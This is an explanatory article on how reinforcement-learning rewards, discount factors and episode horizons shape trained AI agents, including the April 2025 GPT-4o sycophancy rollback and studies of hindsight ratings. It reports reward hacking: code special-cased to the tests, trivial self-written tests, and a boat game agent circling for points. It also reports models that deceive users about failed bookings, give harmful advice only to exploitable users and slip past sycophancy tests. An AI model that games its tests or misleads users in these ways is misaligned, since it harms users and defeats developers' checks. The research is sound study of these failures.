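# Short-term reward and long-term developer intent in trained AI agents

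## What do reward, time horizon and developer intent mean for a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring procedure returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. Developers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to turn them into agents, which work on a task over many steps by writing code, running commands or searching the web. Training needs a great many of these numbers, so they have to arrive soon, usually within minutes or hours. The results developers want, such as software that keeps working after delivery or advice that proves to be good, can take far longer to appear. An agent trained on the early numbers may therefore become skilled at something other than what its developer wanted.

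### Reward, return and episode

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat learning to keep a room near 70°F. The thermostat is the agent, which acts on the room. The state is the situation the agent faces, in this case the room's temperature, and its possible actions are turning the heater on or off. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns each action a probability in each state. Reward is the number that training uses to reinforce or discourage behaviour. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings. Over many rounds, the training algorithm makes the choices that led to reward more probable, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when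 it is warm.

The training algorithm uses the reward number to change the thermostat's policy, and the policy need not contain any trace of that number. This account doesn't require the thermostat to want its reward. Whether more capable systems come to want reward is a separate question.

Rooms take time to warm up, so the benefit of switching on the heater may come several steps later. For this reason training usually reinforces an action according to its return, the sum of rewards from that step onward, with later rewards possibly weighted less:

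G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ...

Here r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ.

Suppose an agent takes three actions and receives rewards of 2, 0 and 10, with gamma at 0.9. The return at the first step is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. At the second step it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and at the third it is 10. The second action earned no immediate reward, but its return is 9 because a reward of 10 came one step later. That return excludes the initial 2, which came before the action. With gamma at 1, the three returns are 12, 10 and 10. With gamma at 0, they are 2, 0 and 10, so training gives the second action no credit.

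Reward is summed over an episode, which is a stretch of actions that share reward in training. Nothing that happens after the episode affects how those actions are reinforced. An episode doesn't have to coincide with a conversation or a working session. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research on the motives that training might produce, gives the example of a model that does a piece of work and then, for a separate reward, checks it for mistakes. The work and the check are different episodes even if they are in the same transcript. Several transcripts can also form a single episode if their combined output determines one reward.

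During training, a discount factor below 1 gives rewards less weight the later they arrive, and rewards after the end of an episode don't count at all. The optimisation horizon is how many steps ahead the training method still counts reward when it reinforces an action.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict each next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model has learned a lot but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers correct this by training the model to imitate good responses to example instructions.

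Next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, took fairly little data by later standards. Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for imitation, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

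In the newest stage, a program replaces the reward model. It might compare an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or run tests on code. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the optimisation stays the same and only the source of the reward changes. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on this kind of training, describes imitation as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and checkable tasks as teaching judgement. Developers have quickly come to rely more on checkable tasks. Tülu 3, an open model whose recipe Lambert describes, used only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, as a finishing step. DeepSeek made such training the centre of its recipe for R1, and developers have since expanded it to produce coding agents. In writing about GPT-5.5, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that it uses reinforcement learning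 to train its reasoning models to reason.

The terms used for the thermostat also apply to language models. For a model answering a checkable question, *Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token. The model is the policy, and a verifier gives a single reward once the response is complete. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts training on human preferences, where an episode is a single response, with training agents. An agent's episode has many steps, and its actions include tool calls that change its environment. It receives a reward for completing the task, and sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way. Many researchers leave out the smaller rewards. For example, the coding and tool-using agents in *Expanding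 LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) receive a reward only at the end of the episode, for success.

A single reward at the end of a task assigns credit to individual steps only crudely. If the rewards over three steps are 0, 0 and 1, and gamma is 1, then the return is 1 at every step, whatever each step contributed. Group-relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, works in much the same way. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of four pass the tests, the passing attempts score +1 and the failing ones −1, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. A clever fix and a sloppy workaround in the same passing attempt therefore both get +1. This matters more as tasks grow longer, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives it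 as the reason for adding rewards for individual steps.

Lambert reports that virtually all training on human feedback leaves later rewards undiscounted (gamma = 1), because the reward applies to the response as a whole. Lambert thinks discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls are separate decisions, and Zhang and colleagues already write the agent's objective with gamma below 1. When gamma is 1, only the end of the episode limits which rewards count in training.

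### Three horizons in one billing service

For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to build a billing service that works out what each customer owes, sends the invoices and records the payments. The state consists of the instructions, the code so far and the output of the commands the agent has run. The agent's actions are editing the code and running commands. After about two hours, the agent submits its work, and a program runs the visible tests, which the agent could read while it worked. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends.

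The developer also wants the service to bill customers correctly a year later, and wants an engineer who has never seen the code to be able to update it when a tax rate changes or the company starts selling in another currency. Developer intent here means everything the developer wants the system to achieve, including results that appear long after training has assigned the reward.

Three lengths of time are easy to confuse here, and none of them determines the others. The first is the optimisation horizon, which ends at submission, after two hours. The second is the developer's period, which is a year. The third is the period that the trained model itself cares about, if it cares about anything.

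The developer's interest in how the code works over a year does not lengthen the optimisation horizon. Few developers could delay a training run for twelve months to see how the invoices turn out. They can write in the prompt that the code must last, and the agent may well act on the request, but training still reinforces attempts based on the results of the tests at submission.

The optimisation horizon also doesn't determine what the model cares about. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on deliberately short-sighted training, gives the example of models that are trained only to predict the next token but still produce coherent paragraphs. This coherence falls short of concern for the future, but it shows that a one-step training target can produce behaviour organised over many steps.

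Redwood Research adds that models that care about quite different things could do well in the same training. With one reward at the end of the episode and no discounting, a model that cared only about the return on its current action would behave just like one that cared about the reward for the whole episode, because the two quantities are equal. A model that wanted to keep its influence after deployment might also score well in order to be deployed. Someone watching the training run would have trouble telling these models apart. The billing agent could also not care about any span of time and have only a collection of habits that tend to make tests pass.

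Even if a model did have goals for the coming year, they would not necessarily match what the developer wants from it. The developer needs a model with some version of both long-term goals and shared aims, or else one whose habits happen to produce the right results without either.

### A wrong proxy and a short horizon

Passing the visible tests is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Proxies can lead to reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what the designer intends and the reward they specified. Suppose the billing tests check five sample invoices, and the agent reads them and writes code that recognises those five customers and returns the expected totals. The code passes every test but bills a sixth customer incorrectly.

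Agents can still hack rewards that are checked automatically. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that checkable rewards effectively eliminate the risk of reward hacking because they tie the reward to ground truth. That is close to right for a sum with one known answer, and a program does avoid the errors of a learned reward model. But a set of tests is ground truth only for the cases it covers. Verma's book on rewards computed by programs mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When Farquhar and colleagues had an agent write its own tests before writing the code, ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass.

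The agent that recognises five customers exploits a bad measurement. An agent can also fail its developer when the measurement is good, because reward stops being counted too early. We can tell which has happened by imagining that the same measurement is repeated every day throughout the developer's year and that all of it counts towards reward. If high reward would then mean that the developer got what they wanted, the measurement was sound and the horizon was too short. If the developer could still fail to get what they wanted despite high reward, the measurement is a bad proxy for it.

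A reward can measure what the developer cares about but cover too short a period. Suppose an agent writes billing software, and its reward is the share of invoices that auditors find correct when they check every invoice against the customer's contract on the first day of operation. The agent writes the current tax rates into forty separate places in the code because that is quicker than building a single table. Every invoice is correct on the first day. When the rates change in January, engineers find only thirty-six of the forty places, and some invoices are wrong. The agent didn't game any check or mislead anyone, and its first-day invoices were what the developer wanted. If the reward had also counted audits through January, training would have favoured the table.

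In the opposite case, the reward arrives after twelve months, undiscounted, and depends on how few customers dispute their bills. The optimisation horizon then matches the developer's period. The agent can earn the reward with accurate bills, but it can also earn it by burying the dispute form, or by rounding every bill down, which customers rarely complain about and which costs the company money all year. Waiting a second year would not help and might make things worse, since longer tasks, as Farquhar and colleagues argue, give an agent more opportunity to tamper with its oversight.

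Every short horizon is formally a wrong proxy, since "right on the first day" stands in for "right all year", and the definition of reward as a mismatched specification covers both faults. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. A more careful audit on the first day does not address what happens in January, and a longer wait does not address the buried form. The original arrangement, visible tests at the moment of submission, has both faults, so if a billing service fails in its eighth month, the failure alone is not enough to tell which fault caused it.

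## When is it optimal for an agent to take the quick reward?

An agent that takes a shortcut may have solved exactly the problem its training posed. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that pays 1 now or do sound work that pays 10 after 20 steps, and can't do both. The shortcut is worth 1 whatever the discount factor. The sound work is worth 10γ^20, so it wins only if

10γ^20 > 1, which means γ > 10^(−1/20) ≈ 0.891.

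The sound work is worth about 8.2 when gamma is 0.99, so the agent should do it, but only about 0.39 when gamma is 0.85, so the agent should take the shortcut. At the lower gamma, even a perfect learner with unlimited data would take the shortcut every time, because doing the sound work would be a mistake by the standard its designers gave it.

If gamma is 1, so that delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, but the episode ends at step 15, the reward of 10 at step 20 never counts. The sound work is worth 0 and the shortcut is still worth 1. Raising the delayed reward from 10 to a million makes no difference. If the episode lasted until step 20 and the only problem were a low discount factor, designers could compensate with a larger delayed reward. At gamma 0.85, the sound work is worth more than the shortcut if its reward is more than about 26.

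### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The weights that discounting gives to all future steps add up to a simple total:

1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ)

This total is the effective horizon. It is 100 steps at gamma 0.99 and fewer than 7 at gamma 0.85. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning programs that search through a tree of possible actions usually use the formula to set how deep they search. Discounting itself has no cut-off at the effective horizon. At the break-even gamma of 0.891, the horizon is only about 9 steps, yet a reward 20 steps away is still worth as much as the shortcut because it is ten times as large.

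A low discount factor is sometimes the right one. Among the uses of discounting, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, list modelling a task that may end at an unknown time. If a project has a 15% chance of cancellation at every step, a reward 20 steps away has only a 4% chance of ever arriving (0.85^20), and the project will last fewer than seven steps on average. Taking 1 now is then good advice. The trouble starts when nobody is going to cancel the project and gamma is 0.85 for some other reason. (Discounting need not use the same factor at every step, and other schedules can make preferences reverse as time passes.)

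In the example, the optimal choice is the same for any gamma above 0.891, so raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.999 changes the value of the sound work but not what the agent should do. A policy is called Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove that if a task has a limited length and there are finitely many policies to choose from, the set of optimal policies stops changing once gamma passes some threshold below 1. They call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. It exists because the value of each policy is a polynomial in gamma, and two different polynomials cross only a finite number of times, so the ranking of policies is fixed above the last crossing.

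For tasks with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end, Ayoub and colleagues also show that the optimal policy above the Blackwell discount factor is the one most likely to succeed and, among equally successful policies, the quickest. Below that factor, a faster but less accurate policy can be optimal. In a simplified form of their example, one policy answers after one step and is right 90% of the time, and another takes two steps and is always right. The policies' values are 0.9γ and γ², so the accurate policy is better only if γ is above 0.9.

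The threshold depends on the task. If the sound work took 2,000 steps to pay off instead of 20, gamma would have to exceed about 0.9988. A designer who doesn't know how long the important delays are can't tell which side of the threshold a given gamma is on. The Blackwell optimal policy also depends on when the episode ends. In the version that stops at step 15, the shortcut is optimal at every gamma, so it is Blackwell optimal.

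For tasks that go on indefinitely, designers can maximise the average reward per step over the long run instead of the discounted return, an option listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A finite delay in reward then doesn't lower the agent's long-run average. An agent that earned nothing for 1,000 steps while it repaired a service, and 2 per step afterwards, would score higher than one that earned 1 per step from the start.

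But maximising average reward doesn't always mean waiting for the larger reward. Suppose the original choice repeats forever, with a new job available as soon as the last one is done, and the shortcut takes one step. Shortcuts then average 1 per step, while a sound job earns 10 over 20 steps, an average of 0.5. The agent should take the shortcut every time, even though it doesn't discount. Sound work would be the better choice only if each job earned more than 20.

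### Why designers shorten the horizon anyway

Setting gamma very close to 1 makes credit assignment (working out which actions were responsible for a reward) harder, even though it would seem the safest choice. Many other things happen between an action and a distant reward, and most of them are effectively noise when judging that action. Moghimi and colleagues explain that as gamma approaches 1, the updates of a common family of training methods vary much more from sample to sample, which makes training unstable and slow. A lower gamma discounts more of the later reward but gives a clearer signal about the rest.

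Jiang and colleagues found that planning less far ahead can help even when computation isn't a constraint. They distinguish two discount factors. One is part of the problem and determines how well a policy actually performs. The planner uses the other, which can be lower, to choose its policy. The planner has no exact model of its environment, so it estimates from limited data which state tends to follow each action.

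The main experiment used 1,000 randomly generated decision problems with 10 states and 2 actions each. The planner built its estimated model from between 5 and 50 short recorded runs. It then found the best policy for that model at discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and the researchers scored each policy in the true environment at 0.99. In a typical problem, an intermediate discount factor gave the lowest loss. Very low ones missed later rewards, and very high ones also did worse. The best discount factor rose with more data, but on average it stayed well below 0.99 at every amount of data tested.

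Their explanation is overfitting. With gamma at 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state, and errors about what happens next can't affect it. As gamma rises, more and more policies become optimal under some possible model of the environment. With 10 states and 2 actions, the count reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more candidates there are, the more likely the planner is to choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong. Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

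loss ≤ R (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) √( log(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

Here γ_eval is the discount factor used to score the policy, γ is the planner's discount factor, and R is the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times each action was observed in each state. The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the problem requires, and it falls to zero as γ reaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It rises with γ and falls with more data, so the best γ usually lies between zero and γ_eval.

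This result depends on the kind of problem. In the random problems, every action leads to one of five states by chance, so an early choice soon stops mattering and the planner loses little by ignoring the distant future. In the example with a reward of 10 after 20 steps, however, the sound work would be worth less than 0.0004 at gamma 0.6, and the planner would not choose it however much data it had. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a follow-up by Jiang, Singh and Tewari on planning with accurate models, relates the loss from a short horizon to the structure of the rewards and of the environment.

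Applying the 2015 result in practice also requires evaluating the agent over the long horizon. Jiang and colleagues shortened the planner's horizon but still scored it on the long one, which is how they could tell that the shorter one helped. A developer who trains and evaluates an agent over the same short horizon can't detect any long-term reward lost by shortening it.

### Adding rewards along the way

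Designers can also leave the horizon unchanged and give the agent extra rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. This speeds up learning, but it can change which policy is optimal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and gets 100 for reaching its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. The bicycle now gains 2 points for going forward and loses 1 for going back, so it can go back and forth for ever, gaining a point each time. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

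Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be a guess at how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the extra rewards along a path are added up, every potential cancels except the first and last. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at each later step. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Likewise, from any state s along the path, the value of every available action shifts by −Φ(s), so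 the best action doesn't change.

In the bicycle example, with gamma at 1, the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. Moving back takes those 3 points away, so a round trip earns nothing from shaping and loses 2 points for the moves. Wiewiora (2011) gives another reason why potentials are harmless. For several learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates, which experience then corrects.

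Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials, or a rescaling of the original rewards, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. To use one safely, the designer needs to know more about the environment.

The best-known example of such a loop comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for getting around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as shaping rewards that weren't potential-based and so changed the optimal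 policy from finishing the race to circling.

A longer horizon would not have made the boat finish the race. If the game continued, the total value of the circuits would grow without limit as gamma approached 1, while the boat could finish only once. Potential-based shaping might not have helped either, because it preserves whatever policy was optimal for the original reward, and OpenAI had used the game's score as the reward, believing that it reflected finishing the race. To use the theorem, the designers would first have needed a reward for finishing.

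For the same reason, proper shaping can't make the sound work optimal in an episode that ends at step 15. The potential could rise with each step of sound work, but the agent would lose all the reward this added when the episode ended, so the shortcut would stay optimal. A designer who wants the agent to start work that won't be finished in time has to break the rule and reward the unfinished work according to its estimated future value.

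### When the only reward comes at the end

In a language model it isn't obvious what counts as a step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a set of training environments for agents, describes treating each token, each complete response or the whole interaction as one step. With gamma at 0.99, the effective horizon would be 100 responses if each response is a step, but only 100 tokens, or a few sentences, if each token is. Reasoning models write far more than that. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on hard competition problems. Even with gamma at 0.9999, a reward at the end of such an answer would have only a tenth of its weight when discounted back to the first token.

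This is one reason most developers leave gamma at 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that discounting would suppress the reward for a correct final answer, the signal that training is supposed to strengthen. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a gamma of 1 causes no mathematical trouble because a response always has a finite length.

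When the discount factor, gamma, is 1 and the only reward comes at the end of the episode, delay within the episode does not reduce the return. If a coding agent can pass the tests with a quick hack or with careful work, both earn the same reward, so training does not favour the hack for its speed. But it might favour the hack if the hack is more reliable. Suppose the hack passes the visible tests 90% of the time and careful work passes 70% of the time, because more can go wrong with careful work before the agent runs out of steps. Training will then favour the hack, even without discounting.

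Some developers discount on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. Discounting helps in this game because the good solution is also the quickest way to the reward. Lower values of gamma brought the number of turns down towards the optimum of about 5.6, which requires halving the range each time. Other researchers treat the whole interaction as a single action, which makes gamma effectively 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly, so they limit the number of turns instead.

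Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward for a correct answer according to how many tokens a model used for reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170 while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, lowering the discount factor, gamma, reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts. When they discounted every token, including those in the final answer, accuracy dropped slightly, partly because the model sometimes shortened its answers by leaving zeros off long numbers.

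Ayoub and colleagues point out that in tasks with a pass-or-fail reward at the end, a small penalty per step is equivalent to discounting, so penalizing length has the same effect. In the original example with gamma at 1 and no early end, a penalty of more than 0.45 per step is enough to make the shortcut optimal again.

Without such a penalty, how short-sighted a language model's training is depends mainly on when the episode ends and what the grader can check by then. The billing agent's episode, in which it wrote tax rates into forty places, ended long before January. Raising gamma couldn't have helped, since it was already 1. The developer could have made the grader change a tax rate in a test copy of the service before assigning the reward. The episode would then have included one of January's problems, but only one the developer had thought of.

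Recent work on long tasks mostly fits this account. The method in *Self-Credit* (2026) still starts from a single pass-or-fail reward, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the sparseness of such rewards a fundamental bottleneck. According to Zhang, agents now take from 10 to more than 100 turns in an episode. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task, and cites experiments in which agents trained this way began repeating themselves. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds that training penalises the useful steps in a failed attempt along with the mistake that made it fail.

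These papers are about noise, which is a different problem from short-sightedness. When every token in an attempt gets the same score, the noise affects both early and late actions. This noise makes training slow and erratic, but doesn't by itself give an advantage to actions that bring quick rewards.

The remedies could make the quick reward optimal, because most of them score individual turns or steps, and those scores can be wrong in their own ways. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that credit for a whole episode is coarse, while comparisons between single steps are noisy. Its method combines the two, weighting them for each decision by how improbable the model's response was. Zhang describes a subtler problem with models that score each step of a solution. If training adds up the step scores, an agent can increase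 its total by writing safe steps that contribute nothing to the answer, much as the boat collected targets. One proposed fix values a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum, so adding safe steps doesn't increase the reward.

Even a perfect method of this kind would only divide the credit for a result already available to the grader. The billing agent's developer could use it to find out which edits made the tests pass, but not which of those edits would fail in January.

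## What happens when people judge an answer before its consequences appear?

A program that tests code at least checks what the code does, while a person who rates a chatbot's answer at the end of a conversation often has to guess its consequences. They can tell whether the answer was clear and friendly, but advice about a purchase or a quarrel proves good or bad only after they have rated it.

Suppose a shopper asks which of three televisions has an 8K screen, and none of them does. The shopper would rate a truthful answer 3 out of 5, but would give a 5 to the false answer that the first television has 8K, because it seems to solve the problem. Training on these ratings makes such false answers more likely. The shopper regrets the purchase when the television arrives a week later, but the episode ended with the rating, so the regret doesn't affect the reward. A reward model trained on these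 ratings may learn to score confident good news highly, even for products no rater asked about.

The shopper in this example rated honestly, but the chatbot supplied most of the information behind the rating. It could therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the shopper more optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "foresight value" for the benefit the shopper expects, given what they believe after the conversation. Training on foresight values can raise the expected benefit while the actual benefit falls.

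### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

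OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its account doesn't separate the effects of the changes, so it doesn't prove that the clicks contributed.

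OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. This comparison was unlikely to expose the fault, because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that the new signal had rewarded in training. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

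The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a second account a few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user data looked good. Most of these changes make a sycophantic model easier to catch before release. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

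### Showing raters the outcome first

The direct way to measure this effect is to wait and ask people again, but that is slow and exposes them to bad advice in the meantime. Liang and colleagues instead use a language model to simulate what happens after a user has talked to the chatbot and made a decision, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed. The rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation.

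Their main experiment used an artificial shop. In each round the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one gave a utility of 1. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and rater and simulated the outcomes. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train small open models, some with immediate ratings and others with ratings given in hindsight.

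With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One model, Llama-2-7b, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something that failed their requirement. When the same model was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. In one example, the version trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K screens when neither did, while the version trained on hindsight ratings correctly answered that none of the options had one.

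The researchers then tested another pair of trained models on 200 people. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Average result in the human study | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
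| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two models almost the same before seeing the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better model. For the model optimised for immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the utility they got, though they did for the other model. Optimising for immediate ratings seems to have made those ratings a worse guide to quality.

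Hindsight helps because the simulator works from the product's real features and can ignore the conversation, so the chatbot's description of a product can't change the simulated outcome. For the same reason, the simulator doesn't need to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7b simulated the outcomes itself, utility was 0.12, still far better than −0.71. But if the simulator consistently misses some kind of harm, training won't discourage the chatbot from causing it.

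The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that when a rater compares two policies after seeing N steps of consequences, the difference in utility is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits per step and γ is the discount factor for the user's own future benefits. If benefits range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error is about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. If γ is 0.99, the rater would need to see about 760 steps to get the same accuracy. A single fact settles whether a television was a good buy, but advice about a career has no such early verdict, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Feedback based on outcomes can also bring multi-step reward hacking back.

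### Learning whose approval is easy to win

None of the shoppers could see the product details, so they all had the same weakness. In other settings, only a few users reward bad answers. Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this second case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small models on the approval of simulated users.

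The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In one setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In another, only 2% of users would approve of harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and gave them harmful advice, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This earned the most reward because the other 98% preferred good advice. The models often passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity because the tests didn't contain these cues.

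Williams and colleagues also tried filtering out training conversations that another model judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. These conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so the manipulation didn't depend on a long optimisation horizon. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

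Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed real users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

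Ratings varied with what happened afterwards. Approval was well below average when the conversation contained signs that a user had acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. People can correct a rating in hindsight only if they find out that something went wrong, and most of the users with false beliefs gave no sign that they had found out. These are correlations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe how the same users would have rated a different answer.

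They also tested a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, then looked at the answers the model scored highest. Selecting for its score didn't change the rate of harmful answers much, so this preference model didn't have the bias found in the raw clicks, but it did little to counteract it.

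### What happens to users over weeks and months

Several studies from 2026 measure what happens to people after they first rate an answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. The problems were ones where agreement might do harm, such as whether to end a friendship. People with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people with the other chatbots.

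Over the three weeks, however, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory. They found no difference in emotional well-being or in time spent with others. Letting users choose their chatbot's style would probably not help. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions and 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

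The way people judge a chatbot can change with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence, usefulness and closeness changed over that time, and the changes had more to do with repeated use than with whether the chatbot had personal information about them. A first-day rating is therefore a poor substitute for a later one, even if the chatbot stays the same.

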